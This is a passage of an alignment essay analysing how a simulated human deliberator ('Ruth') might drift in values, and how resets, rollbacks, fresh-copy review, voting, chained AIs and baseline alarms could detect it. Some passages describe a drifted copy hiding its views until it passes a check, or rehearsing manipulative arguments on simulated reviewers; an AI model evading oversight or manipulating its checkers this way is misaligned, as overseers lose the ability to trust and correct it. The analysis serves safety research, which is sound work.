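With Shulman's later checkpoints, new copies don't have to do the reading. The designers let one copy of Ruth study for as long as she needs, save her, and start all further copies from that state. Those copies begin with her knowledge, but also with every other change she underwent while studying. If the designers repeated this a thousand times, each time adding an hour of study to the previous checkpoint, the last one would hold a Ruth who had been thinking for a thousand hours without a reset. They could test each new checkpoint before using it, but they would then be relying on the tests to catch any drift.

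### Can harmless pages stay harmless?

The notes are the only route by which drift can pass from one copy to the next, apart from new checkpoints. If nothing harmful ever got into them, the chain could run for as long as anyone liked. A participant in an online discussion of Christiano's later work sketched how one might argue for this. The sketch concerned copies of a person who split questions into smaller ones for further copies to answer, but it works for handed-on notes as well. With Ruth as the person, it goes like this:

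1. Ordinary pages, meaning those that might reach Ruth from the outside world, are very unlikely to change her values much within an hour.
2. A Ruth whose values are intact never deliberately turns a harmless page into a corrupting one. That would take real work, and she wouldn't want to do it.
3. Some defence catches pages that become harmful by accident. For example, many copies could work with slightly different random variations and then vote.
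4. Therefore the first page is harmless, each harmless page leads to another, and no Ruth in the chain ever drifts.

This is an argument by induction. Mathematicians use induction to prove a claim about every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. The argument is convincing in some subjects, such as the board game Go, where no position will corrupt anybody's values and neither will the smaller problems a player might divide it into. The participant admitted that the argument was sloppy, and mainly wanted to show that it was possible to make a positive case for safety instead of listing dangers that people had thought of and fixed.

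An ordinary induction needs a step that always succeeds, but here the step is only very likely to succeed. For a chain of 88 million hourly runs to have a 90 percent chance of producing no harmful page, the risk per run must be below about 1 in 830 million, which nobody could establish by watching people.

Wei Dai, who expected a lone thinker to go crazy within a few years, granted that some argument like this might work in a world without competing AIs, but thought it would be much trickier than the sketch suggested. One of Dai's objections was that a copy might have a mistaken philosophical epiphany that is bad for its values, and pass it on. The second step doesn't prevent this, because it only excludes deliberate corruption. A copy of Ruth who believes she has discovered that only bees matter will explain this as clearly as she can to help her successors, and her coherent explanation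 may be more dangerous than anything an insane copy would write.

Voting protects against random errors, but not against errors that the copies are all prone to. If random noise corrupts one copy in a hundred, independently of the others, a majority of three copies goes wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But Dai pointed out that the person may be prone to accept certain bad arguments, either by nature or because the setting is so strange. If 60 percent of all Ruths would fall for the argument about bees, a vote among 101 of them would endorse it about 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single Ruth.

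Dai also doubted that the system would keep receiving ordinary pages. Once people have read one of the system's answers, their next question comes from a world the system has already influenced. Somebody could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to write a page that corrupts the next copy. To prevent this, the designers would have to stop all information passing from one use to the next, or extend the argument to cover every part of civilization that the information passes through. The participant who had proposed the induction thought this was the most serious objection to its structure and had no good response.

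In a sealed deliberation, where no outsider sends in questions, the mistaken epiphany seems the more serious problem. But Ruth could still produce a corrupting page herself. Dai thought that a model of the person and some fairly crude optimization might be enough, and Ruth has a model of herself and an unlimited computer. If she asks the computer for the most convincing argument about insect welfare that anyone could write, she is running that optimization on her own mind, even though she means well.

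Dai concluded that a rigorous argument would need a deep understanding of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Without that understanding, nobody can tell in advance whether a system will handle a new philosophical argument well. Dai didn't rule out some counterintuitive way around this, but nobody in the discussion had one. For now, the induction supports long chains of theorem-proving but gives little support to the long chains of moral thought that the deliberator is meant to carry out.

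### A chain of weeks

Tamsin Leake and colleagues at the research group Orthogonal have built a proposal out of short intervals, called QACI after its basic unit, the question-answer counterfactual interval. Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* presents it as a conversation between characters from an anime series, and Leake and Persson set out the mathematics.

Before the AI is launched, someone generates a very large random file on a trusted person's computer, and the person reads it. In reality the file is noise, and reading it has little effect. The definition describes a world that is the same except that the file contains a question. Its output is the person's answer the first time it appears after that, identified by a long signature calculated from the answer and the question together. As in Christiano's proposal, the AI only has to guess at the result.

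The person is first asked for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. Under the definition, the reply is interpreted as mathematics. It may be a finished function that gives every action a score between 0 and 1, in which case the AI looks for an action that scores well. Or it may be an expression that puts a new question to the same person, along with notes on the work so far. In the dialogue's simplest version, this continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase to show that the person has finished.

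In QACI, every question replaces the same file at the same moment, so the person always starts in the same condition and resetting them doesn't require a saved brain. Leake suggests an interval of "about a week", which the person would spend fairly normally, in their own home or office with their own friends. The studies of confinement give little reason to expect anyone to go mad or change their values under these conditions in so short a time.

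The short interval also protects against events outside the person's head. While the person thinks, someone else in the imagined world might launch a hostile AI, which could fill the future with forged answers. The definition selects the answer nearest in time partly to exclude such forgeries. This reduces the risk, but Leake lists an AI launched during the interval as a problem that still needs work.

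Accidents are easier to handle. In the dialogue, a character asks what happens if a truck hits the person in the middle of an interval, or if ideas start to spread because they are catchy. The reply is that the person can arrange the questions in a large branching network, so that when one run returns nothing coherent, the person in later runs can notice and use the work of neighbouring runs. This is a good answer for the truck but doesn't deal with the catchy idea, because a document containing it can still be coherent and the neighbouring runs may well produce the same idea.

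Resetting after a week also doesn't help with shocks that come on the first day. The character who asked about the truck also wonders whether the person might go crazy on realizing that they exist only inside an AI's hypothesis. Leake answers through the characters that some people understand such facts well enough to act sensibly anyway. That may be true, but then the protection comes from choosing the right person. Resets keep that person from getting used to the idea, because every copy that works it out does so for the first time.

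The time budget also limits how much of the file the deliberator can read. The file could run to several gigabytes, and one gigabyte of plain text is roughly 330,000 pages. At two minutes a page, someone reading day and night for a week would get through about 5,000. The chain therefore depends on summaries, which gives power to whoever writes them.

The week isn't a firm limit either, because Leake and Persson's formal definition uses the nearest answer that can be found and sets no seven-day deadline. Since an answer can be any piece of mathematics, the person may also ask for something other than another week of their own time, such as a simulated society that deliberates for a million years. The limit protects the person who writes each answer, as long as they choose to keep working in weeks.

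### Rollback as a filter

Unlike a scheduled reset, a rollback happens only when a run fails a check. The process then tries again from the checkpoint and accepts the first run that passes. This filters the runs, so how well it works depends on the runs the process produces.

Let b be the share of runs that are corrupted, f the share of corrupted runs that pass the check by mistake, and s the share of sound runs that pass. Then:

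share of accepted runs that are corrupted = (b × f) / (b × f + (1 − b) × s)

A fairly good check might pass 5 percent of corrupted runs and 90 percent of sound ones. If 20 percent of runs are corrupted, then out of every 1,000 runs, 10 corrupted ones and 720 sound ones pass. About 1.4 percent of the accepted answers then come from corrupted runs, compared with 20 percent without the check.

Now suppose that 99 percent of runs are corrupted. Out of 10,000 runs, 495 corrupted ones and 90 sound ones pass, so about 85 percent of the accepted answers are bad. The check is as good as before, but there are so many corrupted runs that the ones it passes by mistake outnumber the sound runs.

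The number of failures gives some warning of this. In the better case 73 percent of runs pass, so the first attempt is usually enough. In the worse case fewer than 6 percent pass, and the process needs about 17 attempts on average. Rolling back until a run passes is therefore least trustworthy when it takes the most attempts. It would be wiser to count the alarms and, after ten or so in a row, to distrust the whole arrangement, including the run that finally passes.

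Short runs keep the share of corrupted runs low enough for the filter to work. Suppose the yearly risk of corruption were a constant 5.2 percent, the share of people with psychiatric disorders in the Antarctic study. About 20 percent of runs would then be corrupted after about four years, and 99 percent after about 86 years. The filter would be nearly useless on the 86-year runs.

Even with short runs, errors add up if each accepted run becomes the checkpoint for the next. When corruption is rare, this check misses about one eighteenth of it. With a check and a new checkpoint every year, the yearly risk can be as high as about 1 in 5,300, rather than 1 in 95,000, and still leave a 90 percent chance of ten thousand years without a breakdown. That limit is much easier to meet, but a study of six men in a mock spacecraft is still far too small to confirm that a deliberator meets it.

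These figures also depend on each attempt being different. If the definition is deterministic, restoring Ruth and giving her the same notes produces the same run and the same alarm, so something has to change between attempts. Randomly varying what she sees would make the runs differ, but it wouldn't help if every Ruth eventually turned to beekeeping. A note explaining why the last run failed would change more, but it would also show her what sets off the alarm. If she is sure she is right about bees, she might then leave them out of her answers until she has passed the check.

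## Can fresh copies catch the mistakes of older ones?

Before any rollback, somebody has to decide that a run has gone wrong. A fresh copy is an obvious candidate, because it hasn't been through whatever may have changed the older one. If Ruth has spent forty years keeping bees and concludes that bees matter more than people, a copy of her that started an hour ago can read her conclusion and decide whether it makes sense.

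In the simplest design, called sign-off, the older copy's conclusion counts only if the fresh copy approves it. Alternatively, several fresh copies can vote on the conclusion, or the older copy can argue its case before the fresh one decides.

### The first self keeps a veto

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagined a series of future selves who keep improving their own values until the last one wants things that would appal the first. As a safeguard, a commenter suggested that the second Armstrong would have to persuade the first before the process could continue to a third. Presumably the third would also have to persuade the first, because the commenter thought that the first Armstrong should never be deleted, since he was the only possible basis for keeping the series coherent.

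Giving the first self a veto limits how far later selves can drift in total. If each self only had to satisfy the one just before it, a long run of small changes could add up to a change of any size.

Yudkowsky considered a similar check for CEV in 2004. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether CEV would need such a judge, and thought it would be hard to set one up safely.

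*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that adding such a judge would not make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. Nobody can yet reliably tell a good goal from one that would turn out far worse than extinction, and a judge would have the same trouble. The objection also applies to fresh copies of Ruth, who is deliberating because she doesn't know the answer. She might still recognize a good answer she couldn't have found, as people do with crossword clues, but it isn't obvious that moral questions work the same way.

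### Winning the argument by hypnosis

Another commenter under Armstrong's post wanted to simulate an argument between the self at state 1 and the self at state 7, the last in the series. If the later self convinces the earlier one, the later self's values count as legitimate. If the first self would accept the values of state 4 but not those of state 7, the process goes only as far as the first self can be persuaded.

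Someone asked whether "convinced" included hypnosis, brainwashing and clever manipulation, and how an AI would tell the difference. The later self might not consider these methods cheating. By state 7, it might see hypnosis as a normal and ethical way to communicate with lesser minds, and a slow, honest explanation as a criminal waste of resources that might have saved lives.

The proposer then added a rule that neither self may argue in a way the other would consider brainwashing or unfair manipulation if it had all the facts. The system would also correct any false statement. Another participant replied that "all the facts" presumably meant all the morally relevant ones, and that an AI able to pick those out would hardly need the procedure. This participant suggested restricting the two selves to written if-then statements with probabilities attached, but wasn't sure that this would prevent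 hypnosis or that many racists would give up racism this way. In the proposer's last version, each self receives the facts it considers relevant, and the proposer said we have to accept it if a racist remains racist.

Banning falsehoods doesn't prevent manipulation, because a manipulator can choose which true statements people hear. A later commenter expected to care more about other people after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after hearing a hundred stories of people treating each other badly. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) describes subtler methods that an advanced AI could use when asking people about their values. It could ask certain questions when people were tired or especially alert, use ambiguous wording, or choose its hypothetical cases carefully. For example, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person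 than to pushing someone in front of it, although the cases are formally quite similar.

An older Ruth could do all of this to a fresh one, and might think it was good teaching. With an unlimited computer, she could also rehearse her arguments on simulated fresh copies. If each new wording of a bad argument had an independent 1 percent chance of persuading the fresh Ruth, the older Ruth would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding one that worked within 500 wordings. An argument design therefore needs a limit on what the older copy may simulate beforehand, the same limit that hourly resets required.

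### A chain of slightly cleverer minds

A fresh copy may have trouble following one that has thought for forty years, but it could probably follow one that has thought for a month. Armstrong's 2007 paper "Chaining God" uses small gaps like this to let people guide an AI far more intelligent than they are. People check an AI simple enough for them to understand, that AI checks a slightly cleverer one, and so on. The abstract of a talk by Armstrong describes the aim as turning the hard problem of making an AI friendly into "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

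In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) explained to a mailing list that the AI at the top works out what would follow from a given moral system, and people judge whether they could accept the result. The procedure relies on people being hopeless at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but good at judging them. Armstrong called it "political and imperfect". It is political because the result depends on decisions people make along the way, and imperfect because it is meant to find a suitably great outcome, not the single best one.

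*AGI Chaining*, an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Sotala and Altair, lists what to do when the chain fails. If any mind in the chain declares itself untrustworthy, or another mind accuses it, the chain gathers diagnostic information and starts again from scratch. People also restart the chain if it passes its checks but behaves suspiciously. If it breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed". Caution limits improvement even when nothing breaks, because each new mind can improve only as much as its predecessor can understand.

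For Ruth, a copy with one month of thought could vouch for a copy with two months, and so on for forty years, which makes a chain of 480 checks. If each check had a 99.9 percent chance of being sound, the whole chain would have about a 62 percent chance of being sound. Once a corrupted Ruth passes a check, she and her successors do all the later checking.

The chain can also fail even when every check is honest. In an example from an online discussion of such schemes, each new AI uses ten times as much energy as the last, starting from one watt. Nobody minds at first, but after ten steps the AI uses ten gigawatts. Ruth's growing fondness for bees could pass the checks in the same way, since each copy would find the next only slightly more devoted than herself. The first Ruth's veto might catch this, but she would have to judge a copy forty years ahead of her, which is the difficulty the chain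 was supposed to remove.

### Five votes and a shared blind spot

A single reviewer will sometimes miss an error, so it seems natural to ask more of them. Suppose an older copy's conclusion contains an error, and each of five reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If they miss it independently, the chance that at least three do so is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

So the majority misses about 6 percent of errors. More reviewers would do better still, and fifteen would miss only about 0.4 percent.

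Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share. Every reviewer misses the 10 percent of errors that fall into it. Each reviewer has a one in nine chance of missing any other error, so each still misses 20 percent of errors overall. A majority of five misses about 1.2 percent of the errors outside the blind spot, so it misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.012, or about 11 percent, of all errors. Adding more reviewers can't bring that rate below 10 percent.

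| Reviewers | Misses independent | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 10.0% |

Fresh copies of one person probably share far more than half of their misses, because they have the same brain and upbringing and start from the same saved moment. If Ruth had a headache when the designers recorded her, every member of the panel has it too. Identical runs of a deterministic definition also end the same way, so five copies of Ruth who read the same document in the same room are no better than one reviewer.

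The same limit applies to stored data, according to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report published by the research organization Forethought. Extra copies of each bit protect a computer's data against small random faults, but no arrangement of the data inside the computer will help if a meteor hits it.

The designers could demand a unanimous vote, so that one objection blocks a conclusion. If the five reviewers were independent, they would all miss an error only 0.03 percent of the time. But reviewers also object to sound conclusions. If each wrongly objected to 10 percent of them, requiring unanimity would block 41 percent, compared with about 1 percent under majority voting. Unanimity also wouldn't catch errors that all the reviewers miss because of the shared blind spot.

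### When every copy writes a different answer

Voting works best when there are few possible answers. If each Ruth has to write a complete account of what matters, five of them will write five different accounts, and each may get one vote. In 2016 Christiano proposed a procedure that could help with this. He called it reliability amplification, and although he designed it for AI systems, it could equally combine several runs of a person:

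1. Take three independent runs and let them talk for a while.
2. Ask each run to propose an answer.
3. Let each run approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If each run has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted, two or more of the three will be corrupted about 0.03 percent of the time, and then the procedure probably fails. Exactly one will be corrupted about 2.9 percent of the time. If the sound runs can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the corrupted run's proposal wins a third of these cases, and the overall failure rate stays at about 1 percent. If they can reduce its chance of winning to a sixth, the failure rate falls to about 0.5 percent. Even a modest ability to recognize bad proposals is useful, because further rounds can combine the results of earlier ones.

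Christiano set out several conditions. The sound runs must be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and runs with different good answers can't recognize each other's as good, nothing singles out the bad answer, and its chance of being chosen stays at 1 percent. For a long project, the runs also need a shared plan, so that the others can carry on if the run that devised it fails. Criticizing one another also leaves the runs less time to work on the question.

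He also required the runs to be about equally capable, since a much cleverer corrupted run may dominate the discussion. This rules out the most tempting use of the procedure, which is to have two fresh runs of Ruth check one that has had forty years to prepare her case. The procedure is suited to three runs that have each worked for a month. Even then, it handles only accidents that affect a few of the runs, and like any vote, it fails against an argument that would persuade most of them.

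### Consulting a preserved mind

Review by fresh copies could continue long after the deliberation ends. *AGI and Lock-in* examines whether an institution could pursue the same values for millions of years, and suggests preserving minds to interpret those values. Written records are a poor substitute. For example, nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by modern technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. A preserved brain emulation could answer such questions, and so could an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

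When a hard case comes up, the institution starts the preserved mind from its original state, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgement. For longer work, such as research, it appoints supervisors who spend much less time on the subject but must approve every new insight. They may not be able to tell how valuable an insight is, but they can stop a catastrophe. For example, a fresh copy could refuse a plan to evacuate Europe without understanding the forty years of research behind it.

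Reviewers who examine a corrupted mind may pick up whatever corrupted it. According to the report, a few unaffected reviewers could still raise the alarm, and the institution would then reset everyone involved. That seems reasonable if reviewers vary in susceptibility, but if the problem lies in a blind spot they all share, there may be no one to raise the alarm.

The report's institution, if cautious enough, can also stop its minds from ever reading an argument that keeps causing trouble. In the extreme case, it can halt progress in philosophy altogether. The deliberator can't avoid new moral arguments this way, because she is there to find them.

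### The reviewer's dilemma

Yudkowsky proposed that someone might peek at the outcome, then asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" If the America of 1800 had judged the America of 2000, abolitionists might have been pleased that slavery had gone, but most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition itself if it led to this. Yudkowsky considers it certain that something about the distant future will horrify us, however good that future is.

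A commenter under Armstrong's post gave a similar example of a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. He rejects a good argument because he wrongly objects to women's rights. The commenter concluded that the first self should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments.

Having the fresh copy go through all the arguments would be fair to the older copy, but going through them is what changed the older copy. If a fresh Ruth needs twenty years among the hives to understand why bees matter so much, she will probably end up agreeing, whether the older Ruth was right or had drifted. But if she learns too little, she may reject a sound conclusion because she can't follow the reasoning.

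Christiano described a similar choice in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. You can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. This choice is harder in the simulated deliberation because a fresh Ruth has no later chance to see how things turn out and reconsider.

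Making the reviewer smarter runs into the same problem, because someone has to judge which upgrades are safe. In a joke under Armstrong's post, a man who isn't smart enough to answer an AI's question about his values asks it to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees and asks him for a general rule for deciding which upgrades are safe.

### Partial briefings

The designers could look for a level of knowledge in between. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 conclusions are corrupted. Reviewers with a one-hour briefing, who distrust anything strange, might approve 20 percent of the sound conclusions and 2 percent of the corrupted ones. They would accept 160 sound conclusions and 4 corrupted ones, so about 2 percent of what they accept would be corrupted, but they would reject 640 sound conclusions. After a one-month briefing, reviewers might approve 90 percent of the sound conclusions and 50 percent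 of the corrupted ones. They would reject only 80 sound conclusions, but about 12 percent of what they accept would be corrupted. These figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. The best briefing length depends on whether rejecting a sound conclusion is worse than accepting a corrupted one.

The content of a briefing may matter more than its length. If the older Ruth writes it, she chooses what the reviewers learn. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving the job to several parties. Different copies would receive the evidence and arguments in different orders, and some of them would advise on how to brief the rest. If their verdicts depended on the order, that would be a warning. A separate system could also search for an accurate summary that would make a less-informed copy reject the conclusion, much as a prosecutor looks for the most damaging true account. This is one of the better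 ideas for fresh copies, since the reviewer would also hear the case against the older copy's position. But an accurate summary can also make a good conclusion sound dreadful, as a summary of abolition could have in 1800.

One commenter under Armstrong's post proposed instead limiting how far the values can move. The AI would start with values only two or three steps from a person's present ones, and the person could later raise or lower the limit if their new values supported doing so. This leaves some room for growth, but the person deciding whether to raise the limit will already have changed by two or three steps.

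Yudkowsky suggests trusting warnings more than instructions when nobody can understand the reasoning behind a piece of advice. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Similarly, a fresh copy of Ruth who couldn't understand her older self's argument about bees could agree to protect them without agreeing to give them Europe. This rule limits the damage from a mistake in either direction, but it fails when the right answer is drastic. Someone in 1800 who accepted the advice against slavery only as a warning might have opposed new slave markets and left the existing plantations alone.

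### Other moods and other people

The designers could also vary the reviewers by saving Ruth on different days, so that some copies are cheerful, some are tired and one has just come back from a funeral. The copies could then read the conclusion in different places. This removes blind spots that come from a single moment, such as the headache, and makes it harder for the older Ruth to catch the whole panel in a receptive mood. It seems worth doing, since a few extra recordings cost little compared with the rest of the project.

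Comparing copies of Ruth from different days and moods won't remove the blind spots she has every day. Disagreement between the copies can also be hard to interpret. If only the copy who has been to a funeral takes an argument about suffering seriously, it may be unclear whether she is just upset or is the only one paying attention.

Other people have different upbringings and weaknesses, so as reviewers their misses should overlap less. If the shared fraction of misses fell from half to a tenth, a panel of fifteen would miss about 2 percent of errors instead of 10 percent. Some overlap would remain, because every reviewer would still be human and most would probably come from the same century. The definition would also need detailed data on each reviewer, and somebody would have to choose them.

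A larger problem is that other people can object for reasons unrelated to any mistake. Ruth's sister, for example, may vote against a sound conclusion about insects because she doesn't share Ruth's view that pain matters wherever it occurs. The designers could ask outsiders to judge only the facts and the logic, where they are most helpful, and leave the values to fresh copies of Ruth. But then everyone judging the values would again share Ruth's blind spots.

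## How could drift be detected against a baseline?

Drift detection only has to measure how much the older Ruth has changed from her starting point, whereas a fresh copy of Ruth has to decide whether her older self is right about bees. The baseline for that measurement is either a saved state of Ruth that can still answer questions or a record of her earlier answers.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right* helps explain why the comparison should start there. Yudkowsky imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill someone and think it right, but he argues that it would still be wrong, because "right" refers to the standard he uses now and not to whatever his brain contains later. Even if this theory of morality is mistaken, someone who has taken the pill can't find the damage by consulting their own values.

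The baseline has to be stored where the deliberator can't edit it. A commenter under the essay imagined a magician who rewrites everyone's brain overnight, along with all the records. Nobody could then discover that morality had changed. If the magician had made everyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, bridges would soon collapse and expose the error, but a moral mistake may have no such visible effect. In a mathematical definition, the designers can easily protect the baseline by writing it in as a constant.

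### What to compare

The simplest baseline is a list of moral questions with the answers Ruth gave on the first day. The older Ruth answers the same list, and her score is the share of answers that match. But the list covers only what the designers thought of. If it has no question about bees, her views on them may change over a century of beekeeping without affecting her score. She might also still agree that "everyone deserves respect" after she has started to include beehives in "everyone". And if she remembers her old answers, she can repeat them to avoid detection.

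A score also gives every question the same weight. A Ruth who changes one answer in a hundred scores 99 percent, even if that question was whether to exterminate humanity. The designers could mark a few questions as so important that any changed answer sets off the alarm.

Choices in test cases are harder to fake. The designers could put Ruth in a burning barn with a beehive and a neighbour's dog and see which she carries out, although she may suspect a test if she knows she lives in a simulation. But choices depend on beliefs as well as values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. If he learns that it is in box B, he asks for box B instead, though he still wants the same thing. Values can also change while the choice stays the same. Ruth might once have saved the dog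 because she loved it, and now save it because it keeps badgers away from the hives.

The designers could instead record how often Ruth appeals to evidence, to consistency or to what her neighbours think, and watch for a change. This comparison has the best chance of catching the beekeeper, who can offer no argument that she would once have accepted. But people don't always know or admit their reasons. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. A check on Fred's stated reasons would find nothing wrong, but his mind-state shows that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less.

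The remaining option is to compare the brain model's internal state with the baseline. This doesn't rely on what Ruth says, but it would show differences everywhere, because learning Portuguese or having a bad winter also changes a brain. To pick out the changes that matter, the designers would need to know how brain states correspond to values, and with that knowledge they might not need Ruth to deliberate at all. Researchers can already attempt such measurements inside AI models, which are much easier to inspect than brains.

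It would make sense to use several of these comparisons at once, because differences between their results are informative. If Ruth's answers match the baseline but her choices don't, she may have learned a new fact, or she may be reciting her old answers.

### Spread, muddle and distance

In his paper, Yudkowsky also made an early attempt to measure how far a person's extrapolated wishes have moved from their present ones. He proposed three quantities, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace with something more elegant.

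Spread is the degree to which someone's future wishes are random, unpredictable or too hard to compute. If Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know today, his wishes about bananas show spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps towards it were. It starts from the person's actual decision, which Yudkowsky calls "ground zero". At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, the conclusion is "blankly incomprehensible" to them.

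Distance is the closest thing to a measure of drift, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep a running total of it. For example, the AI could ask what a person named Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more, then ask that wiser Fred for a better definition, and repeat this several times, "keeping track of the increasing distance". Yudkowsky compares this process to climbing a mountain, starting from the foothills of the current self.

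Measuring muddle should catch the Ruth who takes instructions from a beetle, since her log is full of contradictions. Measuring spread can catch some forms of drift. If the designers run many copies of Ruth with small random differences and only 30 percent become devoted to bees, the devotion is probably due more to chance than to a good argument. But a precise estimate takes many copies. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree on some proposition. To match that precision and confidence when estimating the share of Ruths who would agree, the designers would need about 2,650 independent copies.

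High spread early on isn't always a bad sign, because further growth can resolve a question that looked like a matter of chance. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably settle in Australia if they were nicer.

Low spread doesn't prove safety either, because every Ruth might drift into beekeeping. Distance should then reveal the drift, but its definition combines how hard a conclusion is to explain to the first Ruth with how well the deliberator supported it, and these can differ. Evidence about insect nervous systems might take years to explain to her, even if every step towards it was firm. "Bees are wonderful" takes a moment to explain but has no firm support. A drift detector would need to score the two separately.

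The scale also has no obvious place for a conclusion that the present self understands perfectly and detests, because Yudkowsky specifies that a long-distance wish is incomprehensible, "not outrageous or annoying". Designers who worry about drift particularly want to know about outrageous conclusions.

When spread and muddle become too high, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. The simulated deliberation has no programmer to call, so its definition has to specify what happens after an alarm.

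### Seven Armstrongs

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong imagines a series of future selves, each choosing the values of the next. Every step seems reasonable to the self who takes it, but the selves end up somewhere outrageous. Nearly every stage drew an objection from someone in the comments on the post.

| Self | What he decides | An objection from the comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To value other humans more | "More altruism" is not one definite direction |
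| 2 | To become perfectly altruistic towards humans and care more about animals | This widens the circle of "others", which needs its own justification |
| 3 | To care equally about all sentient creatures | Equal altruism is impossible |
| 4 | To care about all living things, because sentience has no clear boundary | An unclear boundary doesn't make all living things equally sentient |
| 5 | To value everything worthwhile, including art, because life has no clear boundary either | Valuing what is worthwhile is circular |
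| 6 | To value everything, because there may be beauty in anything | Valuing everything amounts to valuing nothing |
| 7 | To destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis, because animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks | This is plainly wrong, while the earlier selves had reasons |

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He also argues that he has no reason to accept the last self's values just because they grew out of his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. He imagines someone objecting that this case is different because he would have followed the path willingly, while learning and growing. He thanks the objector for the warning and says that, now that he knows where the path leads, he must change it.

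The comparison with torture goes too far, since torture works without reasons and each of these selves had a reason. But Armstrong is right that approval at every step is not enough. He wants his initial values to dominate when the conflict is large, so he needs a way to detect when it is.

One reply under the post is a dialogue in which a person shows the series to a young AI as an example of what CEV must not do. The AI records the example and asks which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibits it. The request is reasonable because the next chain might lead somewhere else, and the AI can't recognize that chain from a single bad ending.

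The commenters gave incompatible answers. One chose the first transition, because getting several steps right without knowing what you were doing would be quite a coincidence. Another chose the last, because only that one was outright wrong. Someone proposed a rule against automatically extending words that win applause, such as "altruism". The rule would block extending "altruism" to rocks, but people in 1800 could also have used it to oppose extending "liberty" to slaves.

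Another commenter hoped that the later selves would catch their own errors, because extrapolation is supposed to make them smarter. The first Armstrong would probably notice that "value all worthwhile things" is circular, so a smarter fifth one certainly should. Greater intelligence helps with logical errors, but a clever self can also find better arguments for a conclusion that already appeals to it. Making the selves smarter also raises the problem from the joke about the man who couldn't say which upgrades were safe. To answer the AI's question about the forbidden transition, he needed a better mind, but getting one would itself require an upgrade.

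Comparing against the baseline partly avoids this problem, because it can show that the seventh Armstrong is very far from the first without identifying the step that went wrong.

### Thirty steps at 97 percent

Suppose that each state of the deliberator agrees with the state before it on 97 percent of a long list of questions, and that the losses compound. Agreement with the baseline after n steps is then:

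agreement = 0.97ⁿ

If each state agrees 97 percent with the one before it and the losses compound, agreement with the baseline falls to about 40 percent after 30 steps. An alarm set to go off below 95 percent agreement with the previous state would never sound, because every comparison gives 97 percent. An alarm set to go off below 80 percent agreement with the baseline would stop the process at step 8, when agreement falls from 80.8 to 78.4 percent.

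The exact result depends on how the changes combine. If Ruth never changes the same answer twice, the losses add up. If the questions are yes-or-no and each answer has a 3 percent chance of flipping at every step, some answers eventually flip back.

| How the changes combine | Agreement after 30 steps | Baseline alarm at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Always new questions | 10% | Step 7 |
| Losses compound | 40% | Step 8 |
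| Answers can flip back | 58% | Step 9 |

The baseline alarm goes off at about the same time in each case, although the final scores differ greatly. The alarm that compares each state with the previous one doesn't go off in any of them.

Both alarms are still worth having, because the comparison with the previous state is better at catching a sudden breakdown. Suppose Ruth's agreement with the baseline is 94 percent after two steps, then something goes badly wrong in the third and it falls to 82 percent. The baseline alarm stays silent, but the third Ruth differs from the second on at least 12 percent of the questions, so the other alarm goes off.

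These calculations assume Ruth answers consistently, which people don't. If she matched only 90 percent of her own answers when she retook the test a week later, a 95 percent limit would set off an alarm at almost every step, even without drift. The designers should therefore test the baseline copy several times first and measure later changes against her normal inconsistency.

A test also needs enough questions to make false alarms rare. Suppose a copy's true agreement with the baseline is 85 percent, which is above the limit of 80 percent. If the answers vary independently, chance alone would put the score below the limit about 7 percent of the time on a test of 100 questions, and less than once in 10,000 tests with 1,000 questions.

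### Steady drift and random drift

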